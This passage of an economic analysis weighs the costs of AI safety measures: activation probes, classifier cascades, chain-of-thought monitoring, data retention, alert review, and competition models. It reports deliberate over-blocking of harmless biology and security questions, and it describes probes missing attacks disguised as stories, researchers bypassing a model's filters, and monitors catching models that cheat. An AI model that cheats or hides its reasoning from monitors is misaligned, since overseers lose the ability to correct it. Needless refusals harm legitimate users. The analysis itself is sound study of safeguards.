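Google DeepMind has put probes into the versions of Gemini that customers use. Kramár and colleagues tested probes that detect requests for help with hacking. The best were about as accurate as using a separate Gemini model to classify each request, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Their cascade differs a little from Anthropic's: the probe classifies clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests and passes on only the uncertain ones. One such cascade made slightly fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

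The same tests show that a probe that uses little compute can fail badly on text unlike its training material. A basic probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long inputs, such as several software projects pasted together, because the harmless text outweighed the harmful part in the average. The probe the team selected, which looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text, missed 3%.

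The selected probe did much worse when another model rewrote the attacks as innocent-looking stories. It missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text itself, missed 21%. A developer that relied on this probe alone would save a lot of money but let through about twice as many of these attacks as one that used Gemini.

OpenAI has reported a much higher figure for a different approach, a model called Safety Reasoner that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that this reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. If the total includes the reasoning itself, that is an overhead of up to about 19% on everything else. OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what the model reads. It often starts a launch with stricter policies and more computing power, then adjusts them,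 so a filter's overhead can be highest just after a release.

OpenAI has since adopted probes too. Its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 describes newly added "activation classifiers" that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. Filters for customers' conversations are cheap, but not all monitoring is. The system OpenAI introduced in 2026 for its riskiest internal work adds about 20%, as described earlier.

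Academic tests, mostly on much smaller models, measure the saving in time and memory. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), separate classifiers took 50 to 90 milliseconds to judge a prompt, while a probe that shared the main model's calculations added about 4 milliseconds. The built-in monitor in *ADTGuard* (2026) is slower, adding about 2.3 milliseconds for each token the model writes, or more than a second for a 500-token answer.

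A separate classifier also takes up memory on the chips. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a small model with a probe needed 6.5 to 7 gigabytes, while the same model with a separate classifier needed 8 to 22.8 gigabytes. The developer has to provide that memory whether the classifier processes a hundred messages a day or a hundred thousand. Part of a filter's cost is therefore effectively fixed for a developer with few customers.

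### What a cheap probe needs

A probe needs access to the main model's activations while the model runs. A developer that runs its own model has this access, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model. A company that builds a product on another firm's model usually sees only the text going in and out, so if it wants its own filter, it has to pay for a second model to read that text.

Such a company can still build a cascade with a different first stage. In *StepShield* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, fixed text-matching rules settled 74% of the steps at almost no cost, and a language model judged the rest at $0.0003 a step. This cuts the bill for a million steps from $300 to about $77. The saving is much smaller than with Anthropic's probe, which settled about 94% of traffic. Fixed rules would also probably do badly against coded language like "food flavorings".

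Probes have fixed costs as well. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) lists monitors becoming outdated after a model update as a known problem in the field. The developer has to recheck each probe, and often retrain it, for every new model. Training a simple probe is cheap, but Kramár and colleagues found that training one directly on very long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Someone also has to build the probe into the software that runs the model, and a mistake there can undo the protection. In Anthropic's first red-teaming programme, a software error let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Whether this work is worth paying for depends largely on how much inference a developer has to filter.

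A probe can score almost perfectly in tests and still fail in practice. It may be detecting something that merely tends to accompany harmful requests in the test, such as a style of writing, and it can then miss attackers who write differently. The public tests of Anthropic's system cover only weapons, and Google DeepMind's main tests cover only hacking. A developer that wants to block several kinds of harm may need more probes. The probes themselves add little cost, but each one sends its own share of traffic to the expensive second stage.

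The low refusal rate of early 2026 didn't carry over to more capable models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model, because it judged that Fable 5 could really help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, the company rewrote the filter's constitution and retrained the filter, which cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The filter still blocked questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

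## What else does safety cost on each use?

A filter's cost mostly appears on the developer's computing bill. Other per-unit costs are harder to see because they fall on customers, who wait longer, get a worse answer, or avoid both by buying from someone else.

### Reasoning that a monitor can read

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A second model that reads this reasoning can catch misbehaviour that isn't visible in the answer alone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how well this works and what it costs.

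OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict things about a model's behaviour. It built 13 evaluations, which span 24 environments and fall into three types. The first type changes the model's situation, such as by adding a hint, and tests whether the monitor can identify from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. The second uses problems with only a few possible solutions and tests whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. The third tests whether the monitor can predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated.

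OpenAI then trained a family of models, using about 100 times as much computing power to pretrain the largest as the smallest. (Pretraining is the first stage of training.) It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that did equally well on standard tests of maths, science and programming. In general, a small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computing for each token, so more of its thinking can happen in its activations, which a monitor that reads only text can't detect.

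OpenAI uses the term *monitorability tax* for the extra computing power or lost ability that comes with switching to the smaller model. The small model has about the same ability as the large model at low effort but uses more computing power. If the developer would otherwise have spent that extra computing power on longer reasoning by the large model, switching slightly reduces ability instead.

Suppose the small model uses a quarter as much computing power per token but needs six times as many tokens to match the large model. It then uses 6 × 1/4 = 1.5 times as much computing power in total, an overhead of 50%. If it needed only four times as many tokens, the overhead would be zero.

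Even then, the customer might have to wait longer, and OpenAI's comparison doesn't count waiting time. Claude Opus 5 writes about 53 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so an extra 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take about a minute and a half. A smaller model usually writes faster, which makes up for some of this delay. Anthropic also sells a fast mode for Opus 5 that is about 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, so it evidently expects some customers to pay much more to avoid waiting. A company that runs jobs overnight would probably care much less about the delay.

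There are other reasons to treat the result as provisional. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's results were very different from the others', perhaps by chance. The ability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off could be different for other work.

Models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, so a developer that already runs its model at high effort to get better answers gets some monitorability at no extra cost. OpenAI also tried asking the model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". This helped the monitor, especially when the original reasoning was short. Most of the improvement came from the model's new chain of thought, and less from what it admitted in its reply. A developer can ask follow-up questions only in suspicious cases. If those make up 1% of exchanges, and each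 follow-up costs as much as the original exchange, the overhead is 1%.

Two papers from October 2026, *Monitorability Is Trainable* and *Learning to Be Monitored*, study training as another way to make reasoning easier to monitor. The second compares three training methods on open-weight models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. A developer would pay for this training once per release, but would still pay some of the per-unit cost if the trained model also wrote longer reasoning.

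### Harmless requests that get a worse answer

False refusals use hardly any computing power, but they can cost a developer sales. Take the developer from the earlier example, which spends $100 million a year on inference, and suppose its annual revenue is $200 million. A filter with a 1% overhead costs it $1 million. If its false refusals drive away customers who bring in 3% of revenue, the developer loses $6 million in sales and saves $3 million in inference. The net loss is $3 million, three times the cost of running the filter.

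Some of these mistakes are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company's filters block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

To limit the disruption from blocked requests, Fable 5 usually passes them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. At launch, this covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate scientific and security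 work would also go to the weaker model.

The filters affect some users much more than the average. A biologist might have used the weaker model for much of the day, while a lawyer might never have noticed the filter. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the filters sent so many of those tasks to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 cost twice as much, according to *Behold Mythos!*, so a security firm had little reason to choose it. A fallback probably reduces the developer's computing bill, because the weaker model is likely to be cheaper to run, but the developer loses sales.

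Programmers soon had more false alarms too. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government restricted access to the model because Amazon researchers had bypassed its filters and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their method more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws, so the new classifier probably did little to stop attackers. It may still have made commercial sense if it helped persuade the government to lift the restrictions, which happened on 30 June.

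*Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists frequent fallbacks and refusals of harmless science questions among the complaints of longtime Claude users, along with Fable 5's high price, its absence from most subscription plans and its rules on storing data. The other complaints make it hard to tell how many sales Anthropic lost because of the filters alone.

### When the model itself changes

A filter affects the model's abilities only when it is triggered. Anthropic says that in sessions without a fallback, Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer filters. Safety training changes the model for every user, and can make it better or worse. In Anthropic's 2021 experiment, for example, prompting models to be helpful, honest and harmless made small models perform worse but large ones slightly better.

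Claude Opus 5, which followed Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, is a more recent case. Anthropic deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. The model triggers fewer cybersecurity fallbacks than Fable 5, and questions about biology and chemistry trigger no fallbacks because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those subjects. This information comes from *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5.

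| | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens written | $50 | $25 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a mix of nine tests | 60 (with fallbacks) | 61 |
| Average cost per task on that index | $2.75 | $2.03 |
| CursorBench, a coding test | 70.5%, at $17.32 a task | 70%, at $8.23 a task |
| Biology and chemistry questions | mostly sent to Opus 4.8 at launch | no fallback |
| Storage of business customers' data | 30 days at launch | not required |

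The comparison doesn't establish a negative safety cost, even though the model with less dangerous training was cheaper and about as good, because it doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out cybersecurity tasks. Opus 5 is newer than Fable 5 and may differ in many other ways, and it makes up more facts and recalls fewer. The comparison does suggest that leaving out a dangerous skill need not make a model much worse at office work and programming. Customers who want the missing skill still lose out, and requests to write attacks still go from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8.

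### Keeping customers' conversations

A filter that checks one exchange at a time can miss an attack spread over many exchanges. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. A developer has to keep conversations for a while to find such patterns.

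Anthropic began storing everything customers sent to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models' responses, for 30 days. It already kept consumer plan users' conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the change affected organisations with "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic had not kept their data.

Storage itself costs very little. If an exchange takes up 10 kilobytes, a billion of them take up 10 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost $200 a month. If the exchanges were 100 times longer, it would cost $20,000 a month.

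The serious cost is lost sales. In its August 2026 risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that businesses used to zero retention would dislike the rule and that it could lose sales as a result, especially if its rivals didn't impose a similar one. OpenAI didn't adopt such a rule and began testing a system that looks for patterns of misuse and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal. The data stays with the customer or in encrypted storage to which the customer holds the keys.

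*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026) adds that Microsoft, which resells Fable 5, told its employees not to use the model for work.

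Mowshowitz says Anthropic also discussed the retention problem in its share prospectus, and he lists it among the reasons the company's revenue grew by "only" 45% in the third quarter of 2026. His other reasons include disappointing Opus models, a strong new model from OpenAI and perhaps a seasonal dip, so we can't tell from the growth figure how much the rule cost Anthropic. The rule was also in full force for only part of the quarter. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that by 2 September Anthropic was backing away from the rule because businesses had trouble using the models with sensitive information.

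The replacement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, moves much of the cost to the customer. A business can keep the data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of misuse and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

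*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep the data on their own servers. More than 100 customers helped design the system. Until it was ready, Anthropic let eligible businesses use Fable 5 with no data retention, giving up some of its ability to spot long-running attacks to keep their business.

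### Checking customers and reviewing alerts

An identity check can restore some of the usefulness lost to a filter. Anthropic gives selected organisations that defend computer systems access to Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters, and planned a similar programme for biologists. The developer pays for each check, and the customer may have to wait for approval. Some customers will probably give up or go to a rival with fewer checks.

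Not having identity checks can also hurt customers. The government's June order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. American customers lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) describes a near-total lack of identity infrastructure around the most advanced AI systems, so other developers might have had the same problem.

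Human review adds a cost for each alert. Suppose a developer handles a billion exchanges a year and its filter flags 0.05% of them, the rate for Anthropic's 2026 system. Reviewing all 500,000 alerts at three minutes each would take 25,000 hours, the work of about 14 full-time employees. At $50 an hour, this would cost $1.25 million a year, or 0.125 cents per exchange. The filter in the first example cost 0.1 cents per message, so reviewing a filter's alerts could cost more than the filter itself.

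A developer can cut this cost by reviewing only a sample of alerts, or only the most serious ones, at the risk of missing real misuse. It can also pass the work to customers, as Anthropic's new system does. This suits some customers, because strict rules govern who may see legal or medical information and their own staff already have clearance. A developer that uses its own staff also has to monitor them. Anthropic logs every time a reviewer opens stored data, and reviewers can't alter the log.

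Review also has a minimum cost if someone must always be on duty. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours each, however few alerts come in. In June 2026, Anthropic announced a round-the-clock team to watch for reports of new jailbreaks. A small developer would also need at least five people for this coverage, though they might have very little to review.

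## How much lighter are fixed costs for a large developer?

In this example, which uses invented figures, two developers have identical safety programmes. Each spends $100 million a year on fixed costs such as research and testing, plus $0.02 on safeguards for every unit it serves. A unit might be a long conversation or a finished task.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Units a year | 10 billion | 200 million |
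| Fixed safety cost per unit | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Per-unit safety cost | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Total per unit | $0.03 | $0.52 |
| Total per year | $300 million | $104 million |

The small developer pays about 17 times as much per unit as the large one, and the whole 49-cent gap comes from fixed costs. The large developer spends twice as much on per-unit safety ($200 million) as on fixed safety ($100 million), while per-unit safety makes up less than 4% of the small developer's safety spending.

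The two developers would therefore benefit from different inventions. Halving the cost of the fixed work would save the small developer 25 cents per unit and the large one half a cent. Halving the cost of the safeguards would save both of them one cent per unit. For the large developer, that cent is worth $100 million a year, as much as its entire fixed programme costs, so it has a strong reason to pay engineers to make its safeguards cheaper. The small developer would save $2 million a year, which might not cover the engineers' salaries.

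*Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023) simulates how a rise in fixed compliance costs affects profits. It compares a start-up with $2 million in annual revenue to a "tech giant" with $20 million. Both pay $200,000 a year in fixed compliance costs, plus variable compliance costs equal to 5% of revenue. Other costs take up the same share of revenue at both companies. The fixed cost then triples to $600,000.

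| | Start-up | Giant |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliance cost, as a share of revenue | 10%, then 30% | 1%, then 3% |
| Variable compliance cost, as a share of revenue | 5% | 5% |
| Operating margin | 13%, then −7% | 22%, then 20% |

The fixed cost takes $400,000 from each firm, which eliminates the start-up's profit but reduces the giant's only slightly. The variable cost lowers both firms' margins by five percentage points. The simulation probably understates the gap, because its giant has only $20 million in revenue, far less than a real one.

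Wu and Liu run PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up, and they want a single standard to replace the patchwork of AI rules, so they have an interest in showing that compliance is expensive. PerceptIn also had compliance costs that the simulation leaves out. A European city asked the company for a plan covering 40 risky scenarios. PerceptIn expected the plan to take 20 days of one person's work and cost $10,000, but it took 400 days and cost $200,000. On average, compliance cost $344,000 per deployment, more than twice what the company spent on research and development for each one. A developer pays costs like these again for each new city or country, so a large company can spread them only if it also does more business in each place.

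### Does a larger developer do more safety work?

The example so far assumes that the small developer spends as much on fixed safety as the large one. It would probably spend less, because $100 million is a lot to spend on a product with 200 million uses. That would shrink its cost disadvantage but probably make its product less safe. The size of both effects depends on how much a firm's safety spending changes with the amount of business it does.

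Tsoy studies this with a model of an AI supply chain in which one provider makes a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot might damage its agency's reputation by giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides how much safety training to add, and then decides how much to sell.

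The main assumption is that accidents that more safety training could prevent cost a firm b/k^β per unit sold, where k is the number of training examples its product has had. Here b sets how expensive accidents are, and β sets how quickly training reduces them. Halving this cost takes twice as much training if β = 1 and four times as much if β = 0.5.

The firm chooses k to make the following sum as small as possible:

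Ab/k^β + λk

The first term is the profit it loses to accidents, and the second is what it spends on training at a price of λ per example. A measures how much profit the firm loses when each unit becomes slightly more expensive to supply, and it is proportional to the size of the market. The firm stops adding examples when the next one would cost as much as it saves, which happens when λ = βAb/k^(β+1). Solving for k gives

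k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

If the provider's training already covers part of k, the firm pays only for the rest.

With β = 1, k is the square root of bA/λ, so a firm whose market is 100 times larger does ten times as much safety training, or a tenth as much per unit sold. Suppose each example costs $100 and bA is $1 million. The firm then uses 100 examples, spending $10,000 on training and losing another $10,000 to accidents. If the market grows 100-fold, the firm uses 1,000 examples, spends $100,000 and loses $100,000. Each use of the product then causes a tenth as much damage on average, but the total damage is ten times larger because there are 100 times as many uses.

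When training reduces accidents more slowly, spending grows more nearly in proportion to the market. A market 100 times larger gets about 22 times as much training with β = 0.5, and less than five times as much with β = 2. Spending per unit always falls as the market grows, because the exponent 1/(1+β) is below one.

The square-root rule greatly narrows the gap in cost per unit between the two developers above. The large one serves 50 times as many units, so it would spend about seven times as much on fixed safety. If it spends $100 million, the small one spends about $14 million, or seven cents per unit. Adding two cents for safeguards brings the small developer's total to nine cents per unit, which is three times the large developer's cost instead of 17 times. But under the same rule, the small developer's preventable accidents would cost seven times as much per unit as the large one's.

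This is a loose use of the formula, which describes the firms that build products, not the company that makes the model. The provider in Tsoy's model bears no accident losses and gains from safety only because safer models earn higher fees. Its safety training grows with the market at first, then levels off once the market is large enough. By then, the firms are paying for training examples of their own, and extra training by the provider is worth only what it saves them on those examples. That saving depends on how many firms there are, because one round of training by the provider helps all of them, but not on how many customers each firm has. A developer with many business customers therefore has more reason to invest in safety than one with a few very large customers.

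Tsoy's main results also assume that all firms are alike, so a "larger market" means more consumers for every firm, not one firm outgrowing another. In an appendix that drops this assumption, each firm's A is proportional to its own output, so a firm that sells more than another also invests more if accidents are equally costly for both. The model also leaves out catastrophes. It deals with errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which happen often enough for a firm to learn what they cost. A firm can't learn from experience what it loses when its model helps someone make a biological weapon, and most of the harm would fall on other people anyway.

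Real companies also have motives besides profit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its safety budget would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

### Does cheaper computing power help?

Size can also lower the price of safety work. Cloud companies often give AI developers they work closely with a better deal on computing power, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example. They modelled what cheaper computing power does when developers are racing to build a powerful new system. Each developer divides its computing power between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster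 less likely:

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and β here are not the same as Tsoy's. Safety is the odds against the developer causing a disaster, so a safety level of 9 means nine-to-one odds, or a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. The exponents α and β set how quickly extra computing power improves safety and performance. The most important number is θ, which sets how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

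Suppose computing power becomes so cheap that a developer buys four times as much for both purposes. Safety changes by a factor of 4^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, performance doubles, and the effect on safety depends on θ:

| θ | Odds against a disaster | Chance of avoiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rise from 9 to 12.7 | 93% |
| 1 | stay at 9 | 90% |
| 1.5 | fall from 9 to 6.4 | 86% |

In the last row, the developer uses four times as much computing power on safety but still has a more dangerous system, because the system is twice as powerful. Economists call the effect of scaling up every input together *returns to scale*. Safety has positive returns to scale when α is larger than θβ, and negative returns when α is smaller.

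A developer could avoid the decline by putting more of its cheap computing power into safety. Jensen and colleagues allowed for this by solving for each developer's best strategy under competition. They again found that, with identical developers, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely only if safety has positive returns to scale. They tested this on many combinations of values but did not prove it in general. θ is probably above zero, since more capable models need stronger safeguards and more evidence of safety, but its real value is unknown, so we can't tell which row of the table is closest to reality.

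The result changes when only one developer gets the discount. If the discount is large enough, its rivals can no longer compete, so it can concentrate on safety and the risk of disaster falls towards zero. But a small discount can increase the risk. Jensen explains in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, that rivals who are only slightly behind may give up safety to catch up. A developer slightly larger than its competitors may therefore be in a worse position for safety than one of several equals.

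The reassuring half of this result depends on a fixed prize for winning. If better performance keeps bringing in more money, as it does for companies with paying customers, even a dominant developer has a reason to keep spending on performance.

### Why scrutiny grows with size

The calculations for the two developers assume that large and small firms have to be equally safe, but a large developer may have to meet a higher standard.

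One reason is that a large developer can harm more people. If one unit in ten million leads to a serious incident, the small developer in the example has 20 incidents a year and the large one has 1,000. Their models are equally safe, but journalists and regulators are much more likely to hear about the large developer's incidents. When many businesses build on the same model, one flaw can also cause trouble for all of them at once.

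Popular models also attract attackers, because a jailbreak takes time to find and is worth more if it works on a model built into thousands of products. This applies mainly to fraud, spam and the resale of jailbreaks. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon cares more about what the model can do than about how many people use it.

A well-known company also has more to lose. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares* (2026) reports that about 90 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's share prospectus cover things that could damage its reputation, brand, business or finances. Companies that sell shares to the public always list risks, but ABC News considered this amount unusual. The story's main picture concerned a false tip that Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had submitted in a murder investigation. The same mistake by an obscure company's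 model might never have made the national news.

In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) worked out how much this uneven scrutiny could help a newcomer. They expect scrutiny to be uneven because some rules apply only to companies that use a lot of computing power for training, and because the public is more likely to discover problems in a model that handles a huge number of queries.

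In one mathematical model, an established company competes with a new one, and customers choose whichever company's AI model performs better. Each company trains its AI model on a mixture of examples, some labelled with the most useful answer and some with the safest. A stricter safety standard requires a larger share of safe examples, which lowers performance by pulling the AI model away from the most useful answers. The established company faces the stricter standard.

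The question is how much data the newcomer needs to match the established company. When the newcomer faces no safety standard at all, the answer goes through three phases as the established company collects more data:

- At first, the newcomer needs about as much data as the established company, so ten times as much for one means ten times as much for the other.
- Later, if the established company collects ten times as much data, the newcomer needs only about 5.6 times as much.
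- Eventually, the newcomer needs hardly any more, however much the established company collects.

The 5.6 comes from an exponent of 0.75, which Jagadeesan and colleagues calculated from measurements of how language models improve with more data. The last phase occurs because more data can't remove the performance loss caused by the safety standard. Even a company with infinite data would have that loss, so a newcomer that doesn't have to meet the standard can match that company's performance with a finite amount of data.

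The advantage shrinks quickly if the newcomer has to meet a standard too. If the established company has unlimited data, the newcomer needs almost eight times as much data each time the gap between the best performance allowed by the two standards halves. When the gap is small, each halving requires more than 15 times as much. The advantage disappears if both companies face the same standard.

In this model, size burdens a company by lowering its performance, so gaining more customers does not lighten the burden. This could help a small company enter the market, but its advantage comes from being less safe, and Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom. The model also considers only whether a newcomer can match the established company's performance, not whether it would survive afterwards. Customers with specialised needs might also choose a company whose overall performance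 is worse.

### When each effect wins

Being large helps a developer most when the required work depends on what a model can do, as with tests for biological weapons. For those tests, the large developer in the opening example pays a fiftieth as much per unit as the small one, and public attention does little to change this.

For everyday accidents, the result depends on whether people judge a developer by its incident rate or its total number of incidents. Suppose the small developer spends $2 million on safety training, or one cent for each of its 200 million units. The table shows what the large developer would spend under three goals, using Tsoy's assumption about how accidents fall with training.

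| Large developer's goal | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate of incidents as the small developer | $2 million (0.02 cents per unit) | $2 million (0.02 cents) | $2 million (0.02 cents) |
| Highest profit, under Tsoy's formula | $27 million (0.27 cents) | $14 million (0.14 cents) | $7 million (0.07 cents) |
| Same number of incidents as the small developer | $5 billion (50 cents) | $100 million (1 cent) | $14 million (0.14 cents) |

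In the first two rows, the large developer always pays less per unit than the small one. In the third, the large developer has to make each unit 50 times safer because it has 50 times as many. With β = 1, this takes 50 times as much training, so both developers pay the same per unit. With β = 0.5, it takes 2,500 times as much, so the large developer pays 50 times as much per unit as the small one.

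Nobody has established a value of β for accidents in general, but the data measurements that Jagadeesan and colleagues used correspond to an exponent of only 0.34. If safety improved that slowly, a growing developer could not keep its number of incidents constant through training alone and would have to add safeguards that run on every use.

Stricter standards are especially expensive for a large developer when they raise per-unit costs. Suppose public pressure leads the large developer in the opening example to adopt safeguards that cost three cents per unit instead of two. The extra cent costs it $100 million a year, as much as all its fixed safety work, and brings its total to four cents per unit. A small developer that does the same fixed work still pays far more, at 52 cents per unit. But a small developer that escapes public attention might spend only $2 million on fixed work and one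 cent per unit on safeguards, for a total of two cents per unit, half of what the large developer pays.

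## When does a per-unit cost put a developer behind its rivals?

A developer whose safeguards cost more per unit than its rival's may fall behind, depending on how the rival responds and whether customers leave. Economists often study this with *Cournot competition*, a model in which firms each choose how much to produce and the price settles at the level that sells everything they make. The model suits AI reasonably well because developers must commit to chips, often years ahead, before they know what they can charge.

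Take a market in which two firms sell identical products. The price is 10 minus their total output, and each unit costs 4 to produce. If the rival sells q₂ units, a firm that sells q₁ earns

(10 − q₁ − q₂ − 4) × q₁

which is highest when q₁ = (6 − q₂)/2. The rival follows the same rule, so each firm sells 2 units at a price of 6 and earns 4.

Now one firm adds a safeguard that costs 0.6 per unit, which is a 15% overhead on inference if inference is the whole production cost. The firm's output rule becomes q₁ = (5.4 − q₂)/2. If the rival kept selling 2, the firm would cut its output to 1.7. But that cut raises the price, so the rival sells more, which makes it profitable for the firm to cut again. Output settles at 1.6 for the firm and 2.2 for the rival.

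| | Firm's output | Rival's output | Price | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety cost | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Firm alone pays 0.6 per unit | 1.6 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.56 | 4.84 |
| Both pay 0.6 per unit | 1.8 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Firm alone pays a fixed 1.44 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.56 | 4 |

When the firm bears the cost alone, running the safeguard costs it 0.96 (1.6 × 0.6), but its profit falls by 1.44. The remaining third of the loss (0.48) comes from lost sales, after allowing for the slightly higher price, and does not appear in the firm's computing bill.

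A fixed cost of 1.44 hurts the firm just as much, but it doesn't change the price or help the rival, because the firm's most profitable quantity to sell stays the same. If the fixed cost were above 4, however, the firm would do better to leave the market, and the rival would then sell 3 units at a price of 7.

As the firm grows, the fixed cost takes a smaller share of its profit, but the per-unit cost does not. Suppose the firm sells in 50 markets like this one and earns 200 in total. One fixed cost of 1.44 covers all of them and takes 0.72% of its profit. The per-unit cost applies in every market, so it still takes 36%.

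Some of the filters described earlier have overheads below 15%, and others have overheads above it. In this model, a 1% overhead would reduce the profit of a firm that bore it alone by 2.6%, and the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's 2025 filters would reduce it by 53%. The firm in this model has a profit margin of a third of the price, and a firm with a higher margin would lose a smaller share of its profit.

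### Costs that every rival bears

*Pass-through* is the share of a cost increase that ends up in the price customers pay. When one firm alone bears the 0.6 per-unit cost, the price rises by 0.2, so pass-through is a third. When both firms bear it, the price rises by 0.4, so pass-through is two-thirds. Because customers then cover more of the cost, each firm loses 19% of its profit, compared with 36% for a firm that bears the cost alone.

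The gap widens with more firms. According to Oxera's *Cartel damages claims* (2018), if one of N firms in a Cournot market has a cost increase, the price rises by 1/(N + 1) of that increase, whatever the firm's market share. If all N firms have the increase and demand is a straight line, as here, the price rises by N/(N + 1) of the increase.

| Firms in the market | Pass-through, one firm bears the cost | Pass-through, all bear it | Profit lost by a firm that bears it alone | Profit lost by each firm if all bear it |
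|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 36% | 19% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 51% | 19% |
| 5 | 17% | 83% | 75% | 19% |
| 10 | 9% | 91% | 100% | 19% |

Extra rivals hurt a firm that alone bears the per-unit cost, because they replace most of the output it gives up and the price hardly rises. With nine rivals, a cost of 0.6 is enough to stop the firm from selling anything.

The exact figures depend on the assumption of straight-line demand. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's competition regulator, explains that some other shapes of demand push pass-through above 100%. It also found that firms typically pass on less of a cost that affects only them than of one their rivals also face, and none of it in a perfectly competitive market. Few studies had measured this difference in real markets, though, and they gave no clear idea of its size.

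A developer can pass on a change in its costs without changing its list prices. When OpenAI made two of its GPT-5.6 models cheaper in July 2026, it kept subscription prices the same and had the models use fewer of a subscriber's credits, according to *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. A developer could similarly pass on a safety cost by tightening usage limits.

A developer falls behind mainly because of per-unit costs that its rivals don't share. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all use probes, so probes probably don't put any of them far behind the other two. Anthropic alone bore the cost of its 30-day storage rule, which OpenAI didn't copy. A law that required everyone to use the same filter would reduce a firm's loss from 36% to 19%, unless customers could easily buy from a developer the law didn't cover.

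### How similar the products are

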